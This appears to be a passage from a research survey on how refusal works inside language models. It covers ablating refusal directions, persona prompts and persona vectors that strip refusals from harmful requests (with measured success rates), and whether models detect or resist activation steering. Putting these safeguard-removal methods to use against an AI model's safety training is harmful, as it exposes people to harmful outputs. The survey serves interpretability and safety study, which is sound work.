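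Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ((hⱼ + αv)W) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (hⱼW) + αvW

The extra term, αvW, does not depend on the attention weights. A head adds the same term whether it puts 70% of its attention on one token and 30% on another, or the reverse. A refusal vector could therefore work without changing any head's attention weights.

Cheng and colleagues found that steering mostly changes what the attention heads carry and what the MLPs receive. When they steered the models but held every head's attention weights at their unsteered values, steering lost only about 9% of its effect on average. It lost 64% when they instead held the information the heads carry at its unsteered values, and 45% when they cancelled the vector's direct effect on the MLPs. These losses overlap, so they do not sum to 100%.

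Just 8% to 11% of the connections downstream of the steering were enough to reproduce 85% of its effect on the models' next-word scores. In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues then compared vectors made by three different methods. The vectors were not very similar, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42, but the sets of connections they acted through overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The connections found for one vector also transmitted most of the effect of another, whereas random sets twice as large transmitted less than 10%. This may be why Joad and colleagues got almost the same behaviour from geometrically distinct directions.

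The researchers translated the extra term in individual heads into the words it made more likely, to see what the vectors contributed. In Gemma, these included "forbidding", "never" and "malignant". Some of the words relate to refusal and others to harm, so a refusal vector may carry information about both. Subtracting it could weaken both the tendency to refuse and the signal that a request is harmful. The study covers only successful steering in fairly small models and does not examine directional ablation.

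### Recognising harm and acting on it

Zhao and colleagues (2025), as described in *Minionese*, tried to separate a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. They took a harmfulness direction from the end of the user's request and a refusal direction from the tokens that follow it. They found that a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak (an input designed to get around safety training) had suppressed its refusal. *HARC* (2026), which proposes training models to tie the two directions together, reports that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

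*Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that amplifying the harm-recognition signal, even strongly, did not produce more refusals, which suggests that recognising harm is not enough to cause refusal. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) offers further evidence from 18 pairs of models, in which post-training mainly strengthened the MLPs' contribution to refusal on harmful requests and did little to improve the recognition of harm. The final quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of that contribution before post-training and 64% after it.

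Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, calls the two steps detection and routing. Detection means that a model's activations distinguish a sensitive topic from others. Routing is the learned process that turns detection into a refusal, a slanted account or a plain answer. Frank tested censorship of Chinese political topics rather than harmful requests, in nine models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters.

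Frank first shows that a linear probe's perfect accuracy can be uninformative. In every model, a probe separated politically sensitive questions from ordinary ones with 100% accuracy, but in Qwen3-8B it was just as accurate after Frank shuffled the labels at random. With only 48 questions and 4,096 activation dimensions, a linear probe can separate almost any 24 of the questions from the rest. Testing probes on topics missing from their training data was more informative. At their best, these probes scored 94–100% with the true labels, while shuffled labels gave about 50%.

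Ablating the political direction ended refusals in all four models that Frank tested. In three of them, human coders judged 17 of 32 answers accurate after the ablation, compared with 15 before, so these models kept their knowledge but did not become much more forthcoming. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, described the wrong event in 39% of its answers after the ablation, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square. The direction that controlled censorship in this model seems to have also carried facts about the topic.

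Frank predicts that detection would survive ablation, but did not repeat the probes afterwards to test this. Reblitz-Richardson ran a check of this kind. The study built a set of moral directions by contrasting moral and neutral versions of stories, fables and everyday statements, and used separate probes to test whether moral content was readable from the activations. In OLMo, Qwen and Llama, the probes were 100% accurate both before and after ablation of the refusal direction.

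This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the probes tested for moral content in general, not for whether the model represented a particular request as harmful. They had also scored 100% at all 25 stages of OLMo's training that Reblitz-Richardson examined, so they could easily have missed a partial loss.

Moral judgement was a more demanding test. On 48 scenarios, OLMo's accuracy rose from 75% to 79% after the ablation and Qwen's fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, but ablating random directions produced changes of similar size. Llama's accuracy fell from 75% to 60.4%, a drop of seven scenarios, while random ablations left it near 75%. After a weaker ablation, Llama still refused 90% of harmful requests but judged four fewer scenarios correctly. In Llama, the refusal direction seems to contain information that the model also uses to judge right and wrong.

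### What the decision to refuse depends on

To find out why Llama differs, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of closely matched requests that led to opposite outcomes, and copied activations from one request into the model's run on the other. Copying everything gave the full effect on the internal signals for refusal and for moral judgement. Copying only the part along the main moral directions showed how much of each effect came from moral content. The results for OLMo, with 42 pairs for refusal, were:

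| Moral directions copied | Share of the full effect on moral judgement | Share of the full effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Moral judgement kept drawing on more of the moral content, while refusal levelled off at about a quarter. A single direction for harm, most of which lies outside the moral directions, reproduced 33% of the effect on refusal and left the rest unexplained. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo depends on a narrow harm signal and largely bypasses the model's wider moral understanding. But the gap between judgement and refusal is uncertain. On a closely related measure, its 95% interval ran from −7 to 39 percentage points, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the matter would take about 140 pairs.

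In Llama, moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so the two decisions seem to rely on much the same information. This would explain why removing Llama's refusal direction also impaired its judgement. Qwen fell in between, but there were too few pairs to place it more precisely.

GPT-OSS-20B may connect recognition of harm to refusal partly through its written reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in all seven cases. Inserting arguments that a request was harmless turned six of ten refusals into compliance. The samples are very small, but this connection could help explain why no single direction removed refusal in this model.

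### A lost link, and whether it was ever a value

The best explanation for the results in OLMo and Qwen2.5 is that ablation breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing. Moral content remains readable and moral judgement is about as good as before, but refusal disappears. OLMo's training history supports this explanation. Its moral directions took shape during pre-training, and fine-tuning then rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, without rebuilding them. Its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the nearest equivalent in the base model. If post-training adds refusal to an existing moral understanding, that would explain why ablation can remove refusal and leave the understanding in place. The separation is less clean in Llama, where the same edit damages moral judgement and leaves about half of the refusals in place.

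A model may represent a request as harmful without any tendency to avoid harm, just as a chemist can know that a substance is poisonous without caring whether anyone drinks it. A readable representation of harm therefore does not show that the model still values avoiding harm but has lost the means to act on it.

Some models recognise harmful requests but rarely refuse them, even without steering. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examined Codestral-Mamba-7B, a coding model with only light safety training. A probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but the model rarely refused the harmful ones, and amplifying its refusal direction made its output incoherent before it produced any refusals. Frank reports that Yi-1.5-9B similarly distinguished sensitive political questions but almost never refused them, although data problems kept that model out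 of the main results. Even in OLMo, recognition made little difference to compliance. On borderline requests, the model complied 77% of the time when it recognised the moral content and 73% of the time when it did not.

One reply is that OLMo and Qwen kept more than a readable signal, since they could still use moral information to judge scenarios after the ablation. That shows working knowledge, but a model could have such knowledge without holding moral values. A better reply is that refusal is only one way a model could show a value. A model that no longer refuses might still choose a harmless task over a harmful one, or warn the user while complying. If it did neither, then on any account that defines values by what a model does, breaking the link would have removed the value too. Repeating the choice experiments of Gilg and colleagues on models without their refusal direction would help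 to settle this, because those experiments measure what a model picks rather than what it knows.

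## How far refusal depends on the active persona

A prompt that casts a chat model as a villain can make it answer requests it would normally refuse, without any change to the refusal direction. Refusal might therefore be a habit of the assistant character that other characters need not share. It might instead be a check that applies whichever persona is active. The experiments on this question used open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They show that changing the persona can remove most refusals, but the effect depends on which character replaces the assistant.

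### What each hypothesis predicts

Call the idea that refusal belongs to the assistant the character hypothesis, and the idea that it works for every persona the safeguard hypothesis. They make different predictions about steering:

| Experiment | Character hypothesis | Safeguard hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Steer away from the assistant | Refusals fall | Refusals stay about the same |
| Steer a harmful persona towards the assistant | Refusals return | Little changes |
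| Suppress the refusal direction under several personas | The personas that refused most change most | All personas change by about the same amount |
| Steer away from the assistant and add the refusal direction | Depends on what the change of persona disrupted | Refusals rise, as they do for the assistant |

The last experiment could show how a persona interferes with refusal. If the model doesn't produce the internal signal for refusal under the new persona, adding the refusal direction should bring refusals back. If the model still produces the signal but it no longer affects the answer, strengthening it should have little effect.

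Some results would fit either hypothesis. A model playing a nurse might decline to help with a poisoning because a nurse would decline, so a refusal from another persona does not prove that a general safeguard exists. A prompt for a harmful persona displaces the assistant, but it is also a request for harmful behaviour.

### Harmful roles and the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on prompts that assign a persona likely to go along with a particular kind of harm. They sampled 1,100 pairs of a persona prompt and a question, covering 44 categories of harm. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% with the questions alone. DeepSeek-V3 classified the answers, and its labels matched a human evaluator's for 91.6% of 200 answers.

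Not all of this increase comes from lost refusals, because some of the questions are harmless without the persona. For example, one prompt describes a business owner known for tax evasion, then asks about reducing overhead costs. When the request itself is harmful, the model may still distinguish it from a harmless one. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found that when role-play overcomes refusal in open models, the internal contrast between harmful and harmless requests stays strong at the request but weakens where the answer begins.

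Steering towards the assistant greatly reduced harmful answers, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the steered model still answered but gave harmless advice. When Llama played an eco-extremist, steering changed its suggestions from vandalism and cyberattacks against polluting businesses to boycotts and reports to regulators. When Qwen played a tax evader, steering changed its recommendations from offshore shell companies to outsourcing and better supplier contracts.

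This supports a broader version of the character hypothesis, in which the assistant brings back its whole way of handling requests, including refusal. It is less clear whether the steered models recognised the harm they avoided. When Qwen played a hacker and the user asked how to evade detection in unsecured systems, the steered model recommended strong passwords and multi-factor authentication. It may have tactfully changed the subject or lost track of the question.

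Steering away from the assistant raised the rate of harmful answers only slightly, and at high steering strengths text quality fell. The small increase is only weak evidence against the character hypothesis, because the persona prompts had already produced harmful answers in most cases. A cleaner test would be to steer the model away from the assistant while it answers harmful questions without a persona prompt, but Lu and colleagues report the effect only with those prompts.

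### Angels and demons

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues tested a much wider range of characters, most of them not designed to be harmful. In the first turn of each conversation, they gave the model one of 275 role prompts and one of ten unrelated questions, then measured where its answer fell on the Assistant Axis. In the second turn, they asked one of 440 harmful questions. They paired every first turn with every harmful question, for 1.21 million combinations (275 × 10 × 440).

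The second answer was harmful more often when the first was further from the assistant persona, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the three models. Distance therefore accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. When the first answer was close to the assistant persona, later answers were very rarely harmful.

Much of the remaining variation probably comes from differences between the characters. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. This difference suggests that safety does not depend only on distance from the assistant, and the fact that harmful answers occurred at all suggests that no safeguard works for every persona. Lu and colleagues conclude that moving away from the assistant "opens up the possibility" of harmful traits. On this reading, the assistant reliably avoids harm, while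 other characters respond to harmful requests according to their own attitudes.

The correlation does not show that distance itself causes harmful answers, because the role prompt stays in the conversation and can affect both the position of the first answer and the content of the second. One example conversation suggests that position matters even under a fixed role prompt. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who deals in insider trading, and it consistently gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's usual range, and it then refused a question about fake passports in half of the runs. However, the passport question was new, and Qwen might have refused it more often than the earlier ones even without this shift.

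A model can play a role without complying with harmful requests. When activation capping kept Qwen near the assistant end of the axis, the model still played the broker but refused the harmful questions or suggested ethical alternatives.

How a model represents its user can also affect refusal. In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat answered harmful requests more often when they steered it to represent the user as altruistic rather than selfish.

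### Steering persona and refusal together

In June 2026, Zhong and Li published the most direct test of how persona and refusal interact, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They made a vector for a "compliant" persona from two sets of eight instructions, one telling the model to answer fully and directly and the other telling it to withhold information. They combined each instruction with 15 questions and used GPT-4o to filter the answers, which left about 200 samples per set. They computed the refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless requests.

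Zhong and Li always added the persona vector at the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In the same run, they either added the refusal direction at other layers or ablated the persona direction. They tested each combination on 313 forbidden prompts. They counted refusals and had GPT-4o score how much harmful information each answer contained, from 0 (none) to 3 (several concrete steps that would help someone carry out the request).

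| Intervention | Llama refusals | Llama leakage | Qwen refusals | Qwen leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 0.05 | 69.0% | 0.32 |
| Persona vector only | 1.6% | 0.61 | 31.9% | 0.99 |
| Persona vector, refusal added 6 layers earlier | 2.6% | 0.01 | 23.0% | 0.01 |
| Persona vector, refusal added 2 layers later | 42.8% | 0.65 | 69.6% | 0.60 |
| Persona vector, refusal added 2 and 4 layers later | 65.5% | 0.22 | 70.0% | 0.48 |
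| Persona vector, persona ablated 2 layers earlier | 1.9% | 0.64 | 28.1% | 1.14 |
| Persona vector, persona ablated at the same layer | 96.8% | 0.07 | 67.1% | 0.37 |
| Persona vector, persona ablated 2 layers later | 85.9% | 0.29 | 75.7% | 0.62 |
| Persona vector, persona ablated 4 layers later | 49.8% | 0.54 | 38.3% | 1.06 |
| Persona vector, random direction ablated 2 layers later | 1.6% | 0.59 | 32.3% | 0.93 |

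The persona vector removed nearly all of Llama's refusals and more than half of Qwen's. The steered models still answered 50 harmless prompts coherently, so the vector had not simply broken them. Zhong and Li conclude that the models compute refusal in earlier layers and that the persona then controls whether the models express it. They call refusal "downstream" of persona in this sense.

Refusals fell without much increase in detailed harmful help. Average leakage stayed just below 1 even in Qwen, and a score of 1 means only general background or warnings. The answers stopped at 150 tokens, though, and longer ones might have leaked more. Zhong and Li labelled 56.2% of Llama's steered answers "degenerate", a label they gave to every answer that was neither a refusal nor harmful. It would therefore cover harmless alternatives like those in the Assistant Axis experiments.

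### Does "downstream" follow?

Much of the pattern in the table follows from where Zhong and Li added the persona vector. Ablating the persona direction two layers earlier could not remove the vector, because it was not there yet. Ablating it at the same layer removes the vector completely. If v is the persona direction with length 1, and the researchers add βv, the result is

(h + βv) − ((h + βv)·v)v = h − (h·v)v

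The strength β disappears because v·v = 1, leaving the same result as ablation without steering. The return of refusals therefore shows only that the steering had been cancelled.

Removing the unsteered models' own activity along the persona direction at that layer barely changed how often they refused. The refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 96.8% in Llama and from 69.0% to 67.1% in Qwen. The models therefore do not need this direction at that layer to refuse, although adding enough of it stops them from refusing.

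In Llama, ablation two layers after the persona vector was added restored refusals to 85.9%, but ablation four layers after restored them only to 49.8%. The vector's effect seems to spread into other directions within a few layers. Adding the refusal direction after the persona vector also restored some refusals, so the steered models could still refuse if that direction was added late enough.

These results do not show that persona normally acts late in the network, because a vector that disrupts refusal wherever it is added would also leave later additions of the refusal direction more effective than earlier ones. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding the persona vector at other layers. If persona controls refusal at a fixed stage, the layers where refusal can be restored should stay the same. If those layers move with the vector, the pattern reflects where the experimenters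 intervened.

The failure of early refusal addition is also hard to interpret. Zhong and Li classified 95.8% of Llama's answers in this condition as "bypass", their label for harmful compliance, yet leakage was only 0.01. Most of these answers were labelled this way because one safety classifier, Llama Guard, rated them unsafe. The answers contained no recognised refusal phrase but also almost no harmful information. Zhong and Li did not test the early refusal vector alone on the forbidden prompts, so that vector could itself have caused the strange answers. They acknowledge that early addition may introduce a separate problem, and they base their main claim on the ablations instead.

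The "compliant persona" vector may also represent something other than a persona. Several of the instructions for withholding information told the model to refuse, so the vector partly contrasts answering with refusing. Zhong and Li argue that it does not simply cancel the refusal direction, because the cosine similarity between the two is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. But a long vector can cancel a lot of the refusal signal even when the cosine is small. For example, a vector of length 20 with a cosine of −0.18 would subtract 3.6 along the refusal direction. Whether that is enough depends on the strength of the refusal signal, which Zhong and Li do not report. The vector could also oppose a different kind of refusal, such as the instructed refusals that Wang and colleagues could not capture with five refusal directions.

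The vector also pointed slightly towards the assistant, with a cosine similarity to the Assistant Axis of +0.10 in Llama and +0.13 in Qwen. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a very compliant assistant stops refusing than that refusal disappears when another character takes over. Similarly, Gilg and colleagues' preference vector overrode refusals of harmful requests in Gemma-3-27B without making the default assistant measurably more evil.

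### Removing refusal under several personas

Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction and tested whether compliance with borderline requests still differed across four persona instructions. Average compliance rose from 75% to 100% in OLMo-3-7B, from 90% to 100% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 70% to 95% in Llama-3.1-8B. In OLMo, the differences between personas shrank towards zero.

This result would be expected if the personas differed only in how strongly they triggered refusal. However, an average compliance of 100% means that every persona complied fully, so no difference could have remained, whatever its cause. A better test would use harder requests that the models still sometimes refuse after the ablation.

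Ablating a persona direction in OLMo gave clearer evidence. Reblitz-Richardson computed the direction from the difference between texts in the assistant's voice and matched texts in a neutral voice. Removing it changed the model's decision on only one of 100 harmful requests, while removing the refusal direction in the same way changed it on 50. This favours the safeguard hypothesis, as does the same-layer ablation in Llama and Qwen. But each test removed only one direction, and the assistant's character probably depends on several.

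### Prompted and steered personas can give opposite results

How researchers create a persona also affects how safe it appears. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave models 25 personality profiles based on the "Big Five" traits of psychology, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. They created each profile once with a system prompt and once by steering, then tested the models on about 380 harmful prompts. These are the average rates of unsafe answers:

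| Model | Prompted personas | Steered personas |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.9% | 3.5% |

The most surprising case was a highly conscientious and agreeable persona on Llama, which was among the safest when prompted but the most harmful when steered, with 81.8% unsafe answers. Stronger trait expression does not explain the difference, because when Li and colleagues matched how strongly the two versions expressed their traits on harmless prompts, the prompted persona gave 3.8% unsafe answers and the steered one still gave 81.8%.

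Part of the explanation seems to be geometric. Of the trait vectors in Llama, the one for conscientiousness pointed most strongly away from the refusal direction. Steering towards conscientiousness therefore also steers against refusal, even though a conscientious character should be more careful about harm. A loss of refusal under persona steering can be a side effect of the vector's direction and reveal little about how the character would behave.

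The choice of steered persona made little difference in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3.5-27B. Unsafe answers ranged from 9.5% to 11.7% in Gemma and from 1.5% to 5.2% in Qwen. Li and colleagues used the same steering coefficient for all four models in this comparison, which does not guarantee an equally strong effect in each. They matched the strength of the personas only on Llama. The stable rates in the two larger models could therefore mean that refusal works for every persona, which would support the safeguard hypothesis, or that the steering barely changed the persona.

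## Whether models notice steering and recover from it

Steering can make a model deny being an AI or answer requests it would normally refuse, but the experiments on identity and refusal judged each answer as a whole, so they do not show whether a model ever returns to its usual behaviour partway through an answer while the steering is still on. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, occasionally does this when researchers steer it off topic, but the main experiments on recovery involved irrelevant topics such as body positions, not the assistant's identity or its refusals. Some models can report that something has altered their activations, and researchers have trained others to do so much more reliably, but a model that detects steering does not necessarily resist it.

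### Steering a model off topic

McKenzie and colleagues use the term endogenous steering resistance (ESR) for a model's recovery from steering while the steering is still active. They looked for it in Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2. Each model answered 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions, fold a fitted sheet or write a business plan. Without steering, the models' average scores ranged from 87.8 to 91.8 out of 100, and no model interrupted itself to start again in 7,892 trials.

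While a model wrote its answer, the researchers added one SAE feature's direction to the residual stream at every token. The feature had to be irrelevant to the question, so they excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answers to it. Where features had labels, they also excluded the more abstract half. They then picked one at random from the rest.

The researchers needed steering strong enough to disrupt the model's first attempt at an answer but weak enough that the model could still write a coherent correction. For each feature, they searched for the strength at which first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average. Few first attempts scored near 30, because most were either largely on topic or completely derailed.

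Claude 4.5 Haiku judged the answers. It split an answer into attempts wherever the model explicitly started over, then scored each attempt on how well it addressed the question and avoided the feature's topic. An answer counted as ESR if it contained at least two attempts and the last scored higher than the first. Four other judge models re-scored a sample of 1,000 answers. Judges agreed 90–96% of the time on whether an answer contained more than one attempt, and all of them found the most ESR in Llama-3.3-70B.

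In one example, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards a feature for human body positions. The model first discussed standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The recovery was incomplete because the second attempt still mentioned Snell's law, which belongs to optics.

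Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of those restarts improved the answer, which gives an ESR rate of 3.8%, or roughly 185 answers. The other four models started over in at most 1.2% of answers, and their ESR rates were all below 1%. The effect does not depend on SAE features. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with vectors made from random Wikipedia article titles gave an ESR rate of 3.6%.

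These figures do not show that larger models resist steering better. McKenzie and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training. They also steered Llama-3.3-70B earlier, about 41% of the way through the network, because that depth produced clearer recoveries. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and the two smaller Gemma models at about 60%. Steering earlier leaves the network more layers in which to correct the disturbance. Depth probably does not explain the whole difference, because Gemma 2 27B also rarely recovered when steered at 48%.

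The method misses cases where a model drifts back to the question without comment. The researchers built a second judge to find such cases, but it gave high scores to answers that a human rated low, so they did not use it for their results. The true recovery rate could be higher than measured in all five models.

### What triggers a restart

When a steered model writes something like "wait, that's not right", it may have detected the disturbance in its activations. A simpler explanation is that it has read its own off-topic words. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues began Llama-3.3-70B's answers with the openings of steered, off-topic answers, then let the model continue without steering.

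| Condition | Answers that start over | Restarts that improve the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, 500 characters of off-topic text | 7.0% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,100 characters | 13.5% | about 95% |
| No steering, 1,500 characters | 11.3% | about 95% |
| No steering, 2,000 characters | 11.9% | about 95% |
| Steering throughout, same questions | 2–3% | about 50% |

Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model doesn't need to monitor its activations to restart. Ongoing steering seems to make correction harder, since restarts succeeded about twice as often without it.

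The difference in how often the model started over is less certain, because the researchers used only questions that had produced long off-topic answers. This excluded cases where the steered model corrected itself early, which lowered the steered rate to 2–3%, compared with 7.4% in the main experiment. The difference in how often restarts succeeded is more certain, because about half of the steered restarts succeeded in the main experiment too.

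When steering was switched off mid-answer in the test, the model did not explicitly go back and start again in more than 86% of cases, even though its weights were intact. It may have silently returned to the question in some of these. Text written under steering stays in the context and can keep influencing the model after steering stops.

### What keeps the answer on topic

After a restart, the model has to keep writing about the question while the vector pushes it away at every token. Its own recent words should help, because a language model tends to continue in the direction of the text so far. McKenzie and colleagues measured how much they help, using 447 episodes of ESR from Llama-3.3-70B. A simple relevance judge scored the text in three conditions:

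| Condition | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Steering from the start, with no on-topic text to build on | 8.7 |
| An unsteered, on-topic opening as long as the model's corrected passage, then steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after it corrected itself, with steering on throughout | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own correction raised it by about 46. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement after self-correction, and the rest is unexplained.

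The researchers consider several explanations for that half. An explicit admission of error may simply be better context than an ordinary on-topic opening, because it marks the earlier text as something not to continue. The restart may also activate features that help keep the answer on track, or the network may use the disturbance itself to identify which direction to suppress. Only the last two would be resistance to steering in a strong sense.

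Selection may also explain part of the gap. A restart counts as ESR only if it improved the answer, so the 54.5 comes only from successful corrections, while the 30.4 comes from new continuations that were not selected for success. A fairer comparison would include failed restarts, or have the model continue several times from each restart and count every result.

### Features, instructions and training

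McKenzie and colleagues then looked for features that contribute to recovery. They compared questions paired with the right answers to questions paired with answers to other questions, and found 26 SAE features whose activity differed. Ablating all 26 during steering reduced restarts in Llama-3.3-70B from 7.4% to 5.5% and ESR from 3.8% to 2.8%. Ablating random features with similar activity did not reduce ESR (4.2%). The 26 features therefore contribute to recovery, but most recoveries do not depend on them.

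The researchers had found the features using the same 38 questions, so they repeated the ablation on 20 new ones. ESR fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from 12 recoveries to 9 with about 240 answers per condition. The change is in the same direction as before but is too small to confirm the effect.

It is not clear what the 26 features do. In 146 recoveries, they were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic passage as in answers that never went wrong, and still 2.1 times as active after the correction. This pattern could mean that they detect off-topic text, but only about half of them respond more to off-topic text, and ablating only those that respond more to on-topic text also reduced recovery. Some have labels about document formatting or the ends of sentences. The researchers conclude that the set contributes to self-correction, but they do not claim to have found a monitoring circuit.

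A simple instruction in the prompt had a much larger effect. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and ESR from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without the instruction.

Training had a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fine-tuned it on invented examples in which a model wanders off topic, admits the mistake and then answers properly. They trained it only on the text from the admission onwards, so that it would not learn to wander. With more of these examples in the training data, the steered model started over more often, but its success rate per restart did not improve. The researchers did not steer the model during training, so a different procedure might do better.

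### Would a model recover its character in the same way?

McKenzie and colleagues list steering towards harmful content and steering along honesty-related directions as open questions. Their results cannot be assumed to apply to the trained character, because they favoured features whose disturbances a model can recognise. They excluded abstract features, such as one concerning the assistant politely rejecting a request, because models "struggle to recognize abstract steering as abnormal". The vectors that researchers use to change a model's persona or suppress its refusals are closer to these abstract features than to features about body positions.

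Steered answers about identity or safety may also lack the cue that triggers a correction. When a model answers a question about probability by discussing sitting and lying down, the off-topic text alone can prompt it to correct itself. But when steered Qwen 3 32B was asked where it came from and said São Paulo, its answer was false but on topic. A harmful answer to a harmful request is also on topic. To correct such answers, a model would have to compare its words with what it represents about itself or about acceptable behaviour. Many models seem to keep that information under steering, so recovery is possible in principle, but the ESR experiments did not test it.

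If models did resist changes to their character, that resistance could protect them from someone steering them towards harmful behaviour. It could also block steering that developers use to make a model more honest or harmless because, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, the model cannot distinguish harmful steering from beneficial steering.

### Training models to detect steering

Teaching models to recognise steering directly, before it affects their words, might make them more resistant to it. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to report whether a vector had been added to their activations and which concept it represented.

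They first worked out why this should be possible. Even without steering, activations vary from prompt to prompt. Suppose this variation follows a bell curve around an expected value μ, and let the matrix Σ record how much activations normally vary in each direction. Steering adds αv to the residual stream. If h is the vector that the detector sees, the best detector computes

s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)

and reports steering when s is large. Steering raises the average value of s by α(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), while the normal spread of s is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). Dividing the rise by the spread gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

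SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The Σ⁻¹ term gives more weight to directions in which activations normally vary little. Suppose there are two dimensions, with variance 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. For a vector of length 1 along the first, vᵀΣ⁻¹v is 1/4 and the SNR is 0.5α. For a vector of length 1 along the second, vᵀΣ⁻¹v is 1/0.25 = 4 and the SNR is 2α, which is four times as high for the same α.

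Detection should also improve steeply with strength. A detector that allows false alarms in 1% of unsteered cases would catch 9% of steered cases at an SNR of 1, 37% at 2 and 95% at 4. In Gemma 2 9B, the trained model detected 0% of injections at α = 0.5, 56% at α = 1 and 94% at α = 2. The formula explains why stronger steering is easier to detect, but the trained model's detection rate rises more steeply than it predicts. An ideal detector that matched the model's rates at α = 1 and α = 2 would also catch about 29% of injections at α = 0.5 and raise false alarms in about 10% of unsteered cases.

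Rivera and Africa made training vectors for 500 concepts by subtracting the average activation for ordinary words, such as "table", from each concept's activation. They added the vectors about two-thirds of the way through the network. Some training examples had no steering. Others had random vectors, and the model learned to respond to these by saying it detected nothing.

The researchers then tested the models on 121 new concepts. Before training, no model detected more than 8.1% of injections. After training, Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. Llama 3 70B detected 86.9%, but Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. None of the seven models raised a false alarm in the main test. In a separate test that varied where the vector was added, Gemma 2 9B raised false alarms in 4–6% of unsteered cases.

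The models had not learned to detect every kind of steering. Rivera and Africa made new vectors for concepts by other methods, gave them all the same length, and tested them on Gemma 2 9B:

| How the vector was made | Cosine similarity to the training method's vector | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, as in training | 1.00 | 89% |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression probe | 0.70 | 64% |
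| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random direction | 0.00 | 0% |

Gemma had learned to recognise a family of directions. The training also taught it to treat random vectors as normal, which may have contributed to its failures on other vectors. A persona vector or a refusal direction might also go undetected, since the tests covered only concepts such as "violin", "justice" and "Python code".

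### Why detection did not bring resistance

Rivera and Africa next tested whether the trained models were harder to steer. They gave five of them 150 factual questions and steered each answer towards a particular wrong one. Every trained model gave the wrong answer more often than its original version:

| Model | Original | Trained to detect steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
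| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

The original models may have given the intended wrong answer less often because steering made them incoherent, not because they resisted it better. Under the strongest steering, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, and incoherent answers don't count as the intended wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent, so they had more chances to give that answer.

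The researchers also steered Qwen 2.5 32B towards complying with 100 harmful requests. At the strongest setting, the original model complied with 19% and the trained model with 55%. Much of this gap existed without steering, when the original complied with 1% and the trained model with 23%. Steering still affected the trained model more, raising its compliance by 32 points (about 42% of the requests it had refused without steering), compared with 18 points (about 18%) for the original.

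Rivera and Africa offer two reasons why detection did not help. One is that the model uses the signal to report steering, not to counteract it. In Gemma 2 9B, the changes caused by different concept vectors gradually turned towards a shared direction through the later layers. Their average cosine similarity to that direction rose from about 0.2 where the vector was added to about 0.75 at the final layer. When the researchers added the predicted final change at that layer, the probability of a detection report was 0.50, the same as after ordinary steering. When they used the original concept vector instead, it was 0.33. For the concept "anger", the final change made "Yes" much more likely as the next word and "No" much less likely.

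Training therefore seems to have linked the injected vector to the word "Yes". It did not reward the model for cancelling the vector or for answering correctly despite it.

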